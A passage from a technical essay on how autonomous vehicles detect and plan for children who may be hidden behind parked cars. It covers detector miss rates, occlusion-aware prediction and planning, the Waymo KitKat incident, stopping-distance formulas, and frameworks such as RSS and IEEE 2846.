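The gap in miss rates between children and adults was statistically significant for every detector. The two most accurate detectors missed children about five times as often as adults. At night the average miss rates rose to 63% for children and 38% for adults, although the one dataset filmed entirely at night contained only 68 children. The whole study included only 591 children.

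Each test used a single camera image, whereas a driverless car has many images per second and usually lidar and radar as well, so 44% is not the share of children it would fail to notice. If misses were independent, a detector that misses a child in 26% of frames would miss the child in five frames running only about once in 800 times. But misses are not independent, because whatever makes a child hard to detect in one frame is usually still there in the next.

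Li and colleagues think the likely cause is that children take up less of the image. If size is the whole explanation, a detector that reliably finds a 1.75-metre adult from 60 metres would find a 1.2-metre child only from about 41 metres, and a car at 25 mph covers the difference in 1.7 seconds. This matters most when the car uses children on the pavement as an early cue. In a dart-out, the child is close and fills much more of the image, so partial occlusion is probably the bigger problem.

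*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the more recent YOLOv12. Cascade RCNN again had the lowest miss rate. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. This is a problem for detecting dart-outs, because a child coming out past a car's bonnet shows head and shoulders first. The study compared poses and hidden body parts, but did not compare children with adults.

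Adding lidar to cameras may improve pedestrian detection only slightly. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) found marginal gains for pedestrians on KITTI, a common research dataset. Training data is another obstacle. According to *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, traditional datasets lack age labels and often fail to represent children in varied conditions. In *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, Sharma, Hade and Tian built a dataset from public-domain images, with a separate class for children.

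None of this research tested a complete driverless car. A developer should measure the gap on its own system, with all sensors running, and report the distance at which the car first detects children and adults of various heights.

### Predicting whether someone will cross

Once the car has detected a pedestrian, it can try to predict whether that person will cross. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, treat this as a yes-or-no question about the near future. The inputs are the car's speed and the position and size of a box around the pedestrian in a series of video frames. Earlier systems also used head direction, body pose or the surrounding scene.

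Most such systems are designed for pedestrians who stay in view. Liu and colleagues blanked out random frames and trained a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct data from noise, to fill in the missing movement. A second network then predicts whether the person will cross. The method was more robust to missing frames than earlier methods on PIE and JAAD, two standard video datasets for this task.

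This could help with a child who walks along the pavement, passes behind a van and comes out at the far end, but it would not help with a child who gets out of a car on the far side and is hidden until the last half second. Random gaps are also easier to fill than one long gap, because they usually have visible frames on either side.

Cars can also err by being too cautious. According to *VLM-VPI* (2026), cars that do not infer intention often brake too early because they misjudge pedestrians who mean to let the car go first.

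### Estimating who might be hidden

To anticipate a pedestrian the car has never detected, it has to reason from other things in the scene. Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving*, proposed an early way to do this. They calculate an emergence probability, the estimated chance that a pedestrian will step out of a hidden area, as

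P = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·z))

where z is a list of observations and w is a list of weights. The observations are the density of parked cars, the density of visible pedestrians, and the distances to the crosswalk, the nearest parked car and the nearest visible pedestrian, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. There is also a constant term. When the car detects nothing of a given kind, the density is 0 and the distance is 1.

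Suppose the weights are −1 for the constant, 2 for each density and −1 for each distance. On an empty street, the formula gives about 2%. With a full row of parked cars close by (distance 0.1), but no crosswalk and nobody in view, it gives 25%. Adding some people on the pavement (density 0.5, distance 0.2) raises the result to 67%.

These weights are invented, but Koç and colleagues also chose theirs by judgement rather than fitting them to records of how often people step out, so the result is better read as a score than a probability. The formula also has no stated time period.

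The researchers tested the method in a simulation of a straight 96-metre street with a 30 km/h speed limit, where most pedestrians were hidden at first. The score determined which of three target speeds the car used. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 1,000, which the researchers treat as directly related to collision risk. All four cars gave way to visible pedestrians on the road who were likely to enter their path.

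| How the car chose its speed | Suburban | Mildly crowded | Very crowded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 km/h | 898 | 652 | 664 |
| 30 km/h, but 10 km/h near a crosswalk | 966 | 856 | 870 |
| Always 20 km/h | 992 | 916 | 956 |
| Speed based on cues | 996 | 986 | 988 |

The cue-based car did best everywhere. It also spent less time in emergency braking, averaging 0.11 seconds in the mildly crowded street, compared with 0.30 to 0.63 seconds for the others. The study did not measure travel time, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from using the cues well and how much from driving more slowly overall. The simulation also treated pedestrians as moving points that reached full speed instantly. Koç and colleagues did not test the scenario closest to the ball problem, children playing football on the pavement, and left it for future work.

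More recent systems learn from recorded traffic to estimate which hidden areas are occupied. Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, MatchInformer, in *Don't double it*. It uses the road layout and one second of visible road users' movements to estimate whether there is a car, a cyclist, a pedestrian or nothing at each point on a grid covering the hidden areas, with points 1.5 metres apart. It then predicts where any hidden road user will go over the next four seconds.

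One way to anticipate pedestrians is to treat other people as sensors. If a car ahead brakes sharply near a crossing, its driver may have seen a pedestrian hidden from the car behind. The driver may also have spotted a parking space, so the system has to allow for several explanations.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained and tested MatchInformer on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. They compared it with an earlier model, SceneInformer, whose precision was 0.0184, meaning that fewer than two in every hundred positions it marked as occupied really were. Much of this is due to how SceneInformer was trained. Because occupied points are so rare, its designers gave each one 50 times the normal weight, and the model then did best by marking a cluster of points around each likely spot. MatchInformer's training matches each real road user to one prediction and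 allows small errors in position, so the model gains less by also marking neighbouring points.

The researchers compared the two using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. It accounts for false alarms as well as misses. In one of their examples, a model finds every occupied point and correctly marks 92% of the empty ones as empty. Because nearly all the points are empty, about nine in ten of its alarms are still false, and the coefficient is only 0.28.

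At the heaviest level of occlusion, with predictions within two metres counted as correct, SceneInformer scored 0.18 and MatchInformer 0.28. A version that did not have to predict movement scored 0.31. MatchInformer improves on SceneInformer, but all three scores are closer to guessing than to perfect prediction. In one illustrated scene, both models located a car that had been visible earlier but missed one that had never been in view. A child behind a parked van has often never been in view either. The data may also understate the problem, because the correct answers leave out any child the recording car never detected.

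### Models that describe the scene

Contextual cues such as a ball, a waving parent or a school gate are easier to describe in words than to reduce to a few numbers. Researchers have therefore turned to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) uses them to predict whether pedestrians intend to cross, because conventional methods often struggle with context and new situations.

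*Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) comes closest to addressing the ball problem. Its model, PR-Reasoner, receives five frames that show a precursor but end before the hazard appears. It must output a description of the scene, the precursor, the likely risk, driving advice and an action that the driving system can use. For a ball rolling out from between parked cars, the precursor would be the ball and the risk would be a child running after it. Because the model outputs each step as text, an engineer can check whether it slowed for the right reason, provided the written reason actually produced the action.

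*INSIGHT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a general vision-language model on 1,000 images from a driving dataset. People had marked one hazard point on each image and explained their choice. After training, the model located the hazards more accurately, and its explanations were closer to the human ones. However, some of the scores measure overlap in wording, and a model can match the wording of a good explanation while being wrong about the danger.

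*What's Hidden Matters* (2026) selected its training cases by how much a hidden road user matters to the car's plan. Training on these cases substantially improved models of every family and size tested. This selection method is sensible because a pedestrian hidden behind a building two streets away makes no difference to what the car should do.

Results on unfamiliar roads are worse. *BD-HazardVLM* (October 2026) tested models on 500 images of roads in Bangladesh, with questions about the type, timing and severity of hazards and the right defensive action. All the models were weak at anticipating risks that had not yet developed, and they almost never reported the benchmark's "reasoning traps". Having only single images to judge from may be part of the difficulty, though people can often recognise from a photograph a place where children might run out.

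Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the two-part system already used in its cars' software. One part combines camera, lidar and radar readings for fast reactions. The other, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, this model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route, even if the lanes are physically clear. The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour.

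In its August 2026 account, Waymo says that vision-language models contribute high-level "hints", but that by themselves they are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness. Slowness matters less for cues that can stay in view for many seconds, such as a school gate or a line of double-parked cars, because the model has time to recommend a lower speed. A ball may appear only a second or two before the child, so the faster part of the system needs to recognise the ball directly.

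A model may also detect a cue that is not there. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns that even the best AI models hallucinate. Waymo therefore uses a separate layer of software to check every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This check can reject a path that would hit a detected object. It might not reject driving past a parked van at the speed limit, which is legal and physically possible, unless its rules also cover people who might be hidden behind it.

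### The KitKat incident: a missed bystander

On the night of 27 October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed a shop cat called KitKat while pulling away from a stop. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) describes security footage of the incident. The cat walked under the front of the car as it waited for passengers. A woman, Meg Brigman, rushed over, crouched and tried to lure it out. Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, reports that the cat was under the car for about 25 seconds. Brigman backed away a couple of feet, and within seconds the car drove off.

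Waymo first said only that the cat darted under the car as it was pulling away. It later explained that it left Brigman out to avoid suggesting she was to blame. A spokeswoman confirmed that the cars have no sensors underneath, and said the car pulled away once the pedestrian had moved out of its path.

The software evidently treated Brigman as someone the car had to avoid hitting, which was no longer a concern once she stepped back. But a person who crouches in front of a car and looks underneath is also indicating that something may be there. Matthew Wansley, a law professor quoted by The New York Times, said that Waymo's cars are good at predicting people's movements but that this one probably could not tell that her crouching might signal a problem.

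The engineer Missy Cummings attributed it to a lack of "object permanence", the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. She told Mission Local that autonomous vehicles "don't have a memory" and that the event was "100 percent foreseeable". Her claim about memory is too broad, because MatchInformer can estimate where a hidden car has gone and Waymo's software combines sensor readings over time. It is not publicly known whether this car had detected the cat before the cat went underneath, since Waymo did not respond to Mission Local's request for the onboard video. Her claim that the event was foreseeable is much stronger, because the Cruise crash two years earlier had shown that a car can drive off with a person underneath.

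A human driver might well have missed the cat too, but would have had a good chance of noticing Brigman. She could also have shouted or knocked on the window. With the driverless car, her only official option was to scan a code on the outside and find contact details on a web page.

The case matters for pedestrians because a toddler can crawl under a car after a toy. This situation is much easier to handle than a dart-out because the car is already stopped and waiting does little harm. Whenever someone crouches beside the car or reaches underneath, a developer could require it to stay stopped until a remote agent or a sensor confirms that the space is clear. The cat was under the car for 25 seconds, which would have been long enough to ask for help.

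### Coincidences and false alarms

A model may appear to use a cue when it has learned something that usually accompanies it. If most crossing guards in the training images wear yellow vests, the model may learn to slow for the vest, so that it slows at every roadworks and ignores a guard in a plain coat. Ordinary test results would still look good because most guards in the test images also wear vests. Engineers can find the mistake by changing one feature at a time in simulation, first removing the vest but keeping the guard, then removing the guard but keeping the vest. Bright clothing poses the same sort of problem in Abele and colleagues' experiment on people.

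False alarms are harder to avoid because dart-outs are so rare. Suppose a child runs out in one of every 10,000 passes along a row of parked cars, and a system warns in 90% of those cases and gives a false warning in 1% of the others. Over a million passes, it gives 90 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one warning in 112 is followed by a child running out. The system may still be useful despite this low rate, because the potential harm is so severe.

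Developers may then be tempted to weaken the response, as Uber did with its one-second braking delay before the Tempe crash. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) discusses a similar problem in robots more generally. A robot that regularly asks a vision-language model to list possible hazards often detours around objects that look dangerous but pose no threat to it.

An autonomous car should match its response to the strength of the evidence. Lifting off the accelerator 50 metres before a school gate does little harm if nobody appears, so it is reasonable even if a child appears only once in a hundred times. Hard braking carries its own risks and should require much stronger evidence, such as a detected person moving into the car's path.

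### What the absence of a cue is worth

Even if detecting a cue justifies extra caution, not detecting one does not necessarily justify less, because the two change the odds of a dart-out by different factors. Let q be the share of dart-outs in which the car detects a given cue beforehand, and f the share of passes without a dart-out in which it detects the same cue. Detecting the cue multiplies the odds of a dart-out by q/f, and not detecting it multiplies them by (1 − q)/(1 − f).

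If a ball precedes one in ten dart-outs but appears in only one in a thousand ordinary passes, seeing a ball multiplies the odds of a dart-out by 100. Seeing no ball reduces the odds by only about 10%, because nine in ten children who run out are not following a ball.

The absence of a cue is more informative when the cue accompanies most dart-outs. Suppose other children are in view in 80% of dart-outs near a school and in 5% of ordinary passes. With a perfect detector, seeing no children would cut the odds of a dart-out to about a fifth of what they were. If the detector found only 56% of the children, the average across Li and colleagues' daytime and night-time images, the odds would fall only to a little over half (treating each case as one child in one image). A developer who wanted to let the car speed up when no children were in view would first need to know how often the detector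 misses them.

It also matters whether the car's sensors have a clear view of the place. If the whole pavement is visible and empty, that is good evidence that nobody is about to run out, but when a van blocks the view, not detecting a child is very weak evidence that no child is behind it. This is a good reason to base the minimum level of caution on what the sensors can see, and to use cues only to raise it.

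The simulation by Koç and colleagues gives this some support. Driving at 20 km/h instead of 30, without using any cues, achieved between 79% and 96% of the cue-based car's improvement, with the largest shortfall in the mildly crowded street. A modestly lower speed was therefore enough to achieve most of the improvement, and the cues were a useful addition.

The main objection is that such a minimum would slow traffic. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that early methods planned for the most dangerous thing that could come out of a hidden area, such as an infinitely long vehicle at maximum speed. They warn that this can lead to inefficient driving and deadlocks in dense traffic, and can even create danger by making the car unpredictable. Waymo's cars had a reputation for excessive caution until they began to drive more assertively, a change Bindley (2025) describes in *Waymo's Self-Driving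 Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*.

The delay depends on how far the car drives at reduced speed. Driving at 15 mph instead of 25 along a 200-metre row of parked cars adds 12 seconds, which is easy to accept outside a school. Doing the same along five kilometres of parked cars adds about five minutes, and many passengers and the drivers behind would object. That delay is a fair argument against assuming the worst everywhere and a good reason to use cues to decide where to slow down most.

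It is a weaker argument against having any minimum. The minimum only has to allow for a child running out at a realistic speed, not for every physically possible event, and it would not apply where the view is open. A car that slows early is also easier for the driver behind to predict than one that brakes hard when a child appears. Choosing the minimum is still partly a judgement about how much delay to accept on a street to protect a child who will usually not be there, and the developer has to make that judgement because no detector or language model can.

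## Choosing a speed when someone may be hidden

A planner can use a minimum level of caution only once it is expressed as a speed. For a car passing parked vehicles, that speed depends on how far ahead a pedestrian would first become visible, how soon the car would start to brake, and how hard it could brake. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide what to assume about an undetected pedestrian.

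### Stopping within the distance in view

Suppose a car is travelling at v metres per second when a child appears d metres ahead, already in its path. During the response time t, the car covers vt metres. It then brakes with a steady deceleration a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a) metres. The stopping distance is therefore

d = vt + v²/(2a)

To find the highest speed from which the car can stop in time, rewrite this as v² + 2atv − 2ad = 0 and take the positive solution:

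v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

| Distance in view | 0.3 s response, 7 m/s² | 1 s response, 7 m/s² | 0.3 s response, 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 6.5 m/s (15 mph) | 3.9 m/s (9 mph) | 5.2 m/s (12 mph) |
| 10 m | 9.9 m/s (22 mph) | 6.7 m/s (15 mph) | 7.8 m/s (18 mph) |
| 20 m | 14.8 m/s (33 mph) | 11.1 m/s (25 mph) | 11.5 m/s (26 mph) |

Doubling the distance in view raises the safe speed by only about half, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A child standing between parked cars could easily come into view four metres ahead, and at that distance the safe speed is 5.7 m/s, or 13 mph.

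A response time of 0.3 seconds is optimistic. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, note that perception software may need up to 0.4 seconds just to classify and track a new road user, and they allow one second for everything up to the response of the brakes. They use a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², near the lower end of what ordinary cars achieve, and warn that it can drop below 1 m/s² in winter. At 1 m/s², even a car with a 0.3-second response and ten metres of view would have to drive at 9 mph to be able to stop in time.

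### Impact speed when the distance is too short

If the child is closer than the stopping distance, the car can still lose some speed before it hits. It has d − vt metres left for braking after the response time, so the impact speed u is

u = √(v² − 2a(d − vt))

If d is less than vt, the car hits the child before the brakes come on, and u equals v. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the results are:

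| Approach speed | Impact speed, child 10 m ahead | Impact speed, child 5 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 22 mph | 29 mph |
| 25 mph | 13 mph | 23 mph |
| 20 mph | Stops in time | 15 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 4 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

If a child appears ten metres ahead when the car is travelling at 25 mph, the car brakes but still hits the child at 13 mph. If it is travelling 3 mph slower, at 22 mph, it stops about 14 centimetres short of the child.

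This happens because braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed rather than the speed itself. A car that starts slightly slower has less speed to lose, and it also travels less far during the response time. Differentiating the formula shows that each 1 mph off the approach speed takes (v + at)/u mph off the impact speed. This ratio is always more than one, and it grows as the impact speed gets smaller. For the car at 25 mph with ten metres to go, it is about 2.3.

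Slowing down beforehand helps less when the child appears very close to the car. At five metres, a car that has already slowed from 25 mph to 20 still hits the child at 15 mph. After a real crash, investigators can use the same formula to estimate what approach speed would have avoided it, if they know when the pedestrian came into view.

### Room to the side

So far the child has been in the car's path from the first moment. A child who steps out from behind a van needs time to cross the space between the van and the car. Graubohm and colleagues use the stopping formula above as a speed limit, but only while a pedestrian could reach the car's path before the front of the car has gone by.

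Their condition leads to a simple rule for a car holding a constant speed. Let L be the distance from the side of the car to the nearest place where a child could hide, and c the child's speed, so that the child needs T = L/c seconds to reach the car's path. If the car is far enough back when the child sets off, it can stop. If it is close enough, it will have passed before the child arrives. The dangerous positions lie between these two, and there are none if the stopping distance is no longer than vT. This requires

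v ≤ 2a(T − t)

The table uses a response time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², and assumes that the sensors detect the child as soon as the child leaves the hiding place.

| Room to the side | Child walks at 1.6 m/s | Child runs at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 10 mph | 1 mph |
| 2 m | 30 mph | 11 mph |
| 3 m | 49 mph | 22 mph |

Moving over by a metre helps far more here than any likely improvement in the brakes. Graubohm and colleagues cite earlier work that found extra distance to the side to be the most important measure against occlusion. Response time also matters a great deal. If it is one second, no speed satisfies the rule for the running child at any of these distances.

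The rule covers only collisions with the front of the car, because a child can run into the side of a car even when it is stopped. On a narrow street with oncoming traffic, the car may have no room to move over, leaving speed as the only thing it can adjust.

### Assuming the worst

A planner that must guarantee no collisions has to allow for everywhere a hidden pedestrian might go. Engineers do this with reachable sets. A road user's reachable set is every position they could occupy at a given future moment, within stated limits on speed and acceleration. Since a hidden pedestrian could be anywhere in the hidden area, the planner assumes there is one at every point of it. If pedestrians can run at up to 3 m/s, one could be anywhere within 1.5 metres of that area after half a second, and within 3 metres after one second. The planner accepts a path only if the car stays clear of this growing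 region or can stop before reaching it.

The vehicle can use its memory of earlier sensor readings to shrink the region where someone may be hidden. If the sensors had a clear view of an empty gap half a second ago, anyone there now has entered since and cannot have moved more than 1.5 metres into it.

The guarantee holds only as long as the limits do, so a cautious engineer may choose extreme ones, but these can force the car to drive impractically slowly. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, gives an example in *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*. A car passes a row of parked cars while a child behind one of them is about to run out at 10 km/h. The car's camera first detects the child when they are 0.3 metres apart along the road. Even at 1 m/s, the car needs more than 0.4 metres to stop, so it would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, which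 is below walking pace. Mobileye calls this "too defensive" and unlike normal human driving.

Mobileye adds that the limit would apply even to a car five metres to the side of the parked cars, but this is less convincing. Its rules let a car cross in front of a running pedestrian only if the pedestrian has room to stop. Mobileye says this takes about 15 metres, but the values it gives (half a second of speeding up at 2 m/s², then braking at the same rate) work out to about five metres. The conclusion still holds for a car passing close to the parked cars.

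Graubohm and colleagues reproduced the finding and then tested milder assumptions. They simulated a car passing a large parked camper van, with one metre to spare, on a street with a limit of 50 km/h. The pedestrian walked at 1.6 m/s, and the car took one second to respond. The calculated speed limit began to slow the car about 20 metres before the van, then fell below 1 m/s for a short distance. It fell that low because, with these values, a car at 1 m/s needs 1.08 metres to stop, and a person could be closer than that before the sensors clear the corner of the van.

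In a harder test, the car passed three camper vans with 0.325 metres of clearance on a street with a 30 km/h limit. The extreme assumptions combined a very slow response, black ice and sprinting pedestrians.

| | No allowance for hidden people | Milder assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest calculated speed limit | None | 0.46 m/s | 0.0064 m/s |
| Average speed past the vans | 8.33 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
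| Time for the whole stretch | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

Even under the milder assumptions, the trip took nearly twice as long, and the car braked uncomfortably, almost to a standstill, at each van. Some risk also remained. The model leaves out children on bicycles and people who jump out of the parked vehicles.

The researchers deliberately chose an unfavourable case, and the limit might have little effect beside small cars with low bonnets, but vans do park outside schools. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that either cities should remove hiding places beside the traffic lane, or the public should openly accept that some of these collisions will happen. They do not think developers should make that choice alone. Removing a few parking spaces near a school gate may well be less disruptive than slowing every car that passes them.

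### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye approached this problem by asking who would be to blame for a crash. Its formal rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), define safe distances, the proper response when a distance becomes unsafe, and who is responsible if a crash follows.

The simplest rule is for following another car. The gap is safe if the rear car would avoid a collision even when the front car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car speeds up throughout its response time before braking only moderately. For speeds v₁ (rear) and v₂ (front), response time t, greatest acceleration p, moderate braking b and hardest braking B, the smallest safe gap is

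v₁t + pt²/2 + (v₁ + pt)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

If both cars are travelling at 25 mph, the response time is half a second, and p = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², this distance is about 17 metres.

For a hidden pedestrian, the rules count the car's response time from the moment it could first have detected the person. The car is not responsible for the collision if it meets two conditions. First, it must not speed up during its response time, and must then brake until it stops or hits the pedestrian. Second, its average speed between first possible detection and collision must be lower than the pedestrian's. A separate rule covers unreasonable speed, which is measured against a value that depends on the posted limit and the road conditions.

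Both averages cover the same period, so the second condition means that the car must travel a shorter distance than the pedestrian. Suppose a child runs 1.5 metres into the car's path at 3 m/s, which takes half a second. A car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² will travel less than 1.5 metres in that time only if it approached at about 7 mph or slower.

Graubohm and colleagues find Mobileye's account seemingly contradictory. Mobileye wanted to preserve normal human driving and rejected very low speeds as too defensive, but its condition may require a car to drive below 10 km/h near a hidden area before anyone has appeared. The researchers also object that RSS mainly serves to exclude responsibility, which is different from showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer who relies on RSS would still have to estimate how often its cars would hit someone without being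 to blame.

### Which assumptions are reasonable?

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, is meant to give developers a common basis for choosing assumptions. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that must be included in the models an ADS uses to judge whether a manoeuvre is safe. For a pedestrian, for example, a developer must state a maximum speed and how sharply the person may speed up or change direction. These bounds are meant to lie between typical behaviour and the physical limit, so a planner allows for a running child but not for an Olympic sprinter.

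IEEE 2846 does not set the values that developers assume. Two developers could both follow it, with one assuming that a child moves at 1.6 m/s and the other assuming 3 m/s. With two metres of clearance to the side, the first developer's car could pass a van at 30 mph and the second's at only 11 mph. An assessor who knows only that a system follows IEEE 2846 therefore knows very little about how it will drive past a school, and should ask for the assumed values and the evidence behind them.

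Some of that evidence can come from the street. According to a presentation on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, people are likely to walk and play in the road where there are no pavements, whereas pavements draw them off the road and let cars safely go faster. This is a sensible general rule, but children still run off the pavement on a school street at drop-off.

Law can also guide the choice. German drivers may generally trust other people to obey traffic rules, but Graubohm and colleagues explain that this principle covers only adults who show no clear sign of impaired judgement. A developer therefore can't use it to justify assuming that a hidden child will wait. Measurements of real children would be an even better guide. European tests of driverless cars use pedestrians moving at 5 km/h, but even young children can run twice as fast.

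### Planning for both outcomes

Even under the same assumptions, planners can differ in how much time they lose. A simple worst-case planner looks for one path that would be safe if a pedestrian appeared at any moment, so it stays slow the whole way. But in a second or two the car will see behind the van, and it can then either stop or speed up. Contingency planning takes advantage of this by preparing a branch for each outcome.

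Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, build such a planner. They point to three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV, respectively, hid another road user from a Waymo car. Their planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles and applies two tests to each piece. A piece passes the "hope" test if it avoids everything in view when traffic behaves as predicted and nobody appears. It passes the "prepare" test if, from the end of that piece, the car could still brake to a stop without hitting anyone in the reachable sets. Among the profiles that pass both, the planner chooses the one that gives the best drive if nobody appears. If none passes, the car carries out the emergency stop it had checked in the previous cycle, a fifth of a second earlier.

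The researchers simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 m/s. Its view shrank from 50 metres to 15, and in some runs a stationary car stood beyond the crest. They compared three versions of the planner. The first ignored hidden areas, kept its speed and could not stop in time. The second had a safety filter, a separate check that overrides the plan if the car might soon be unable to stop. This version did nothing for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not there was a car beyond the crest. When the road was clear, it accelerated rapidly until the filter overrode it again. The third, the contingency planner, slowed smoothly in advance and never triggered the filter.

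The second and third versions both prevented the collision, so the benefit of the branches was a smoother and more predictable drive. The stopping formula still limits the car's speed. With a braking limit of 5 m/s², a delay of 0.2 seconds and 15 metres of view, the highest safe speed is about 11 m/s for any planner.

The test had no pedestrians and assumed perfect sensing of everything in view. In practice, Nyberg and colleagues also limit their reachable sets to road users who obey traffic rules. This is a serious gap for dart-outs, because a child who runs into the road in the middle of a block is usually breaking those rules. A developer could widen the sets to include such a child, but the safe speed would then fall, as it did for Graubohm and colleagues.

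### Accepting a small chance of collision

A car can also drive faster if its controller gives up the guarantee and instead limits the probability of a collision. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) run many simulations from each combination of position and speed and record how often the car gets through safely. While the car drives, a controller looks up the probability of getting through safely and, if it drops below a chosen level, adjusts the acceleration to raise it again.

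In a simulation, pedestrians walked out from behind a parked truck at 1 m/s. In one setting, the designers required at least 90% of runs to be safe. The controller kept 98% of runs safe and took 26.9 seconds, while a worst-case controller kept 100% safe and took 55.5 seconds. In another setting, the designers required 95%. Both controllers kept 98% of runs safe, but the first took 23.5 seconds and the worst-case controller took 31.4 seconds.

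The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. The worst-case controller was crude and braked with the same force whenever it estimated any risk. In the first setting, ordinary cruise control also completed every run safely, and took 32.7 seconds. Each percentage comes from only 50 runs, so a controller with no collisions could still have a true collision rate of several per cent.

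The tolerances would also have to be thousands of times smaller on a public street. Even with a tolerance of one in a million, a fleet that made 10,000 such passes a day would still expect a collision about every 100 days. To check a tolerance that small, a developer would have to know how often people step out, and estimates of that probability are still rough.

### Planning with a belief about who is there

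*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes a planner that keeps 100 hypotheses about what is behind an obstacle, some with a pedestrian and some without, and updates them as new sensor readings arrive. The planner then chooses actions that balance progress, collision risk and the value of getting a better view.

An ordinary update mistakenly treats every moment without a pedestrian in view as evidence that nobody is there, even while the hiding place is still out of view. In one demonstration, this caused the car to speed up into the hidden area and hit the pedestrian. The researchers' method resets its hypotheses about hidden pedestrians until the car can see the hiding place. When planning, it also makes some of the imagined pedestrians surge forward, freeze or turn back, so that the car does not rely on pedestrians walking steadily.

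The researchers ran 600 simulations with five kinds of difficult pedestrian, including one who rushes out when the car is already close.

| Method | Runs ending in a collision | Average time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to visible pedestrians | 82.2% | 6.5 s |
| Fixed rule: slow down near the obstacle | 41.3% | 7.8 s |
| Policy learned by trial and error | 27.5% | 4.2 s |
| Belief-based planner | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

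The fixed rule failed in 86.7% of the runs in which the pedestrian rushed out. This is compatible with the simulation by Koç and colleagues, in which a fixed lower speed produced most of the safety gain, because a fixed speed works only if it is low enough for the distance at which people appear. A designer who finds that such a rule fails should try a lower speed before abandoning the rule. The learned policy never hit the pedestrian who rushed out, but it used nearly the same manoeuvre every time and did badly with people who behaved differently.

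The planner's collision rate depended heavily on the probability it initially assigned to someone being there. When that probability was 80%, 5.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collision rate rose to 12% at a starting probability of 40%, 29% at 20%, and 75% at zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could supply the starting probability, which would be high when a bus is stopped at a crosswalk, for example.

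On a real street, though, a realistic starting probability that someone is hidden might be one in 10,000. A set of 100 hypotheses is too small to represent that directly, and a planner that used the figure unadjusted would hardly slow down. The designer then has to make the planner cautious through the weight given to hitting a child, or by deliberately exaggerating the probability. Either may be reasonable, but the designer should say which was used. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no absolute guarantee and that they tested it only in idealised simulation. A developer could set a maximum speed with the stopping formula and use the method to choose speeds within that limit.

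### Imagined pedestrians on a crosswalk

Waymo (2022) holds a patent, US 11354912, on a more concrete way of tracking people who might be there. As the car approaches a crosswalk, the software divides the crossing into segments and fills it with imagined pedestrians, each with a segment and a speed. It moves them along at those speeds. If a pedestrian should have reached a segment that the sensors can see is empty, the software deletes that pedestrian, and the car responds to those who remain.

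Suppose a van hides three metres of the crossing. An imagined pedestrian walking towards the car's lane at 1.5 m/s would come into view within two seconds. If nobody appears in that time, the software can delete every imagined pedestrian who was walking in that direction at that speed when the two seconds began. It must still keep the slower ones, and add new ones if people could be stepping onto the crossing out of view.

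The method gives a car a good reason to wait briefly and then proceed, where a simple worst-case rule might keep it waiting indefinitely. It is less suited to a row of parked cars, where there is no marked path to divide up. A child standing still behind a van may also start running at any moment, so the car can rule out a hidden child only by seeing the hiding place, however long it waits. In a later patent application, Waymo (2023) describes using observations from many cars to set the characteristics of imagined road users at a given location. Neither patent document establishes that Waymo's cars drive this way.

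### The price of braking late

A developer could program a car to drive at normal speed and brake hard when somebody appears. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* describes planners for road junctions that take this approach. If a hidden vehicle is unlikely, they brake harshly once in 100 crossings rather than softly and unnecessarily in all 100, while still guaranteeing that the car can stop. This saves time, and most passengers would never notice a difference.

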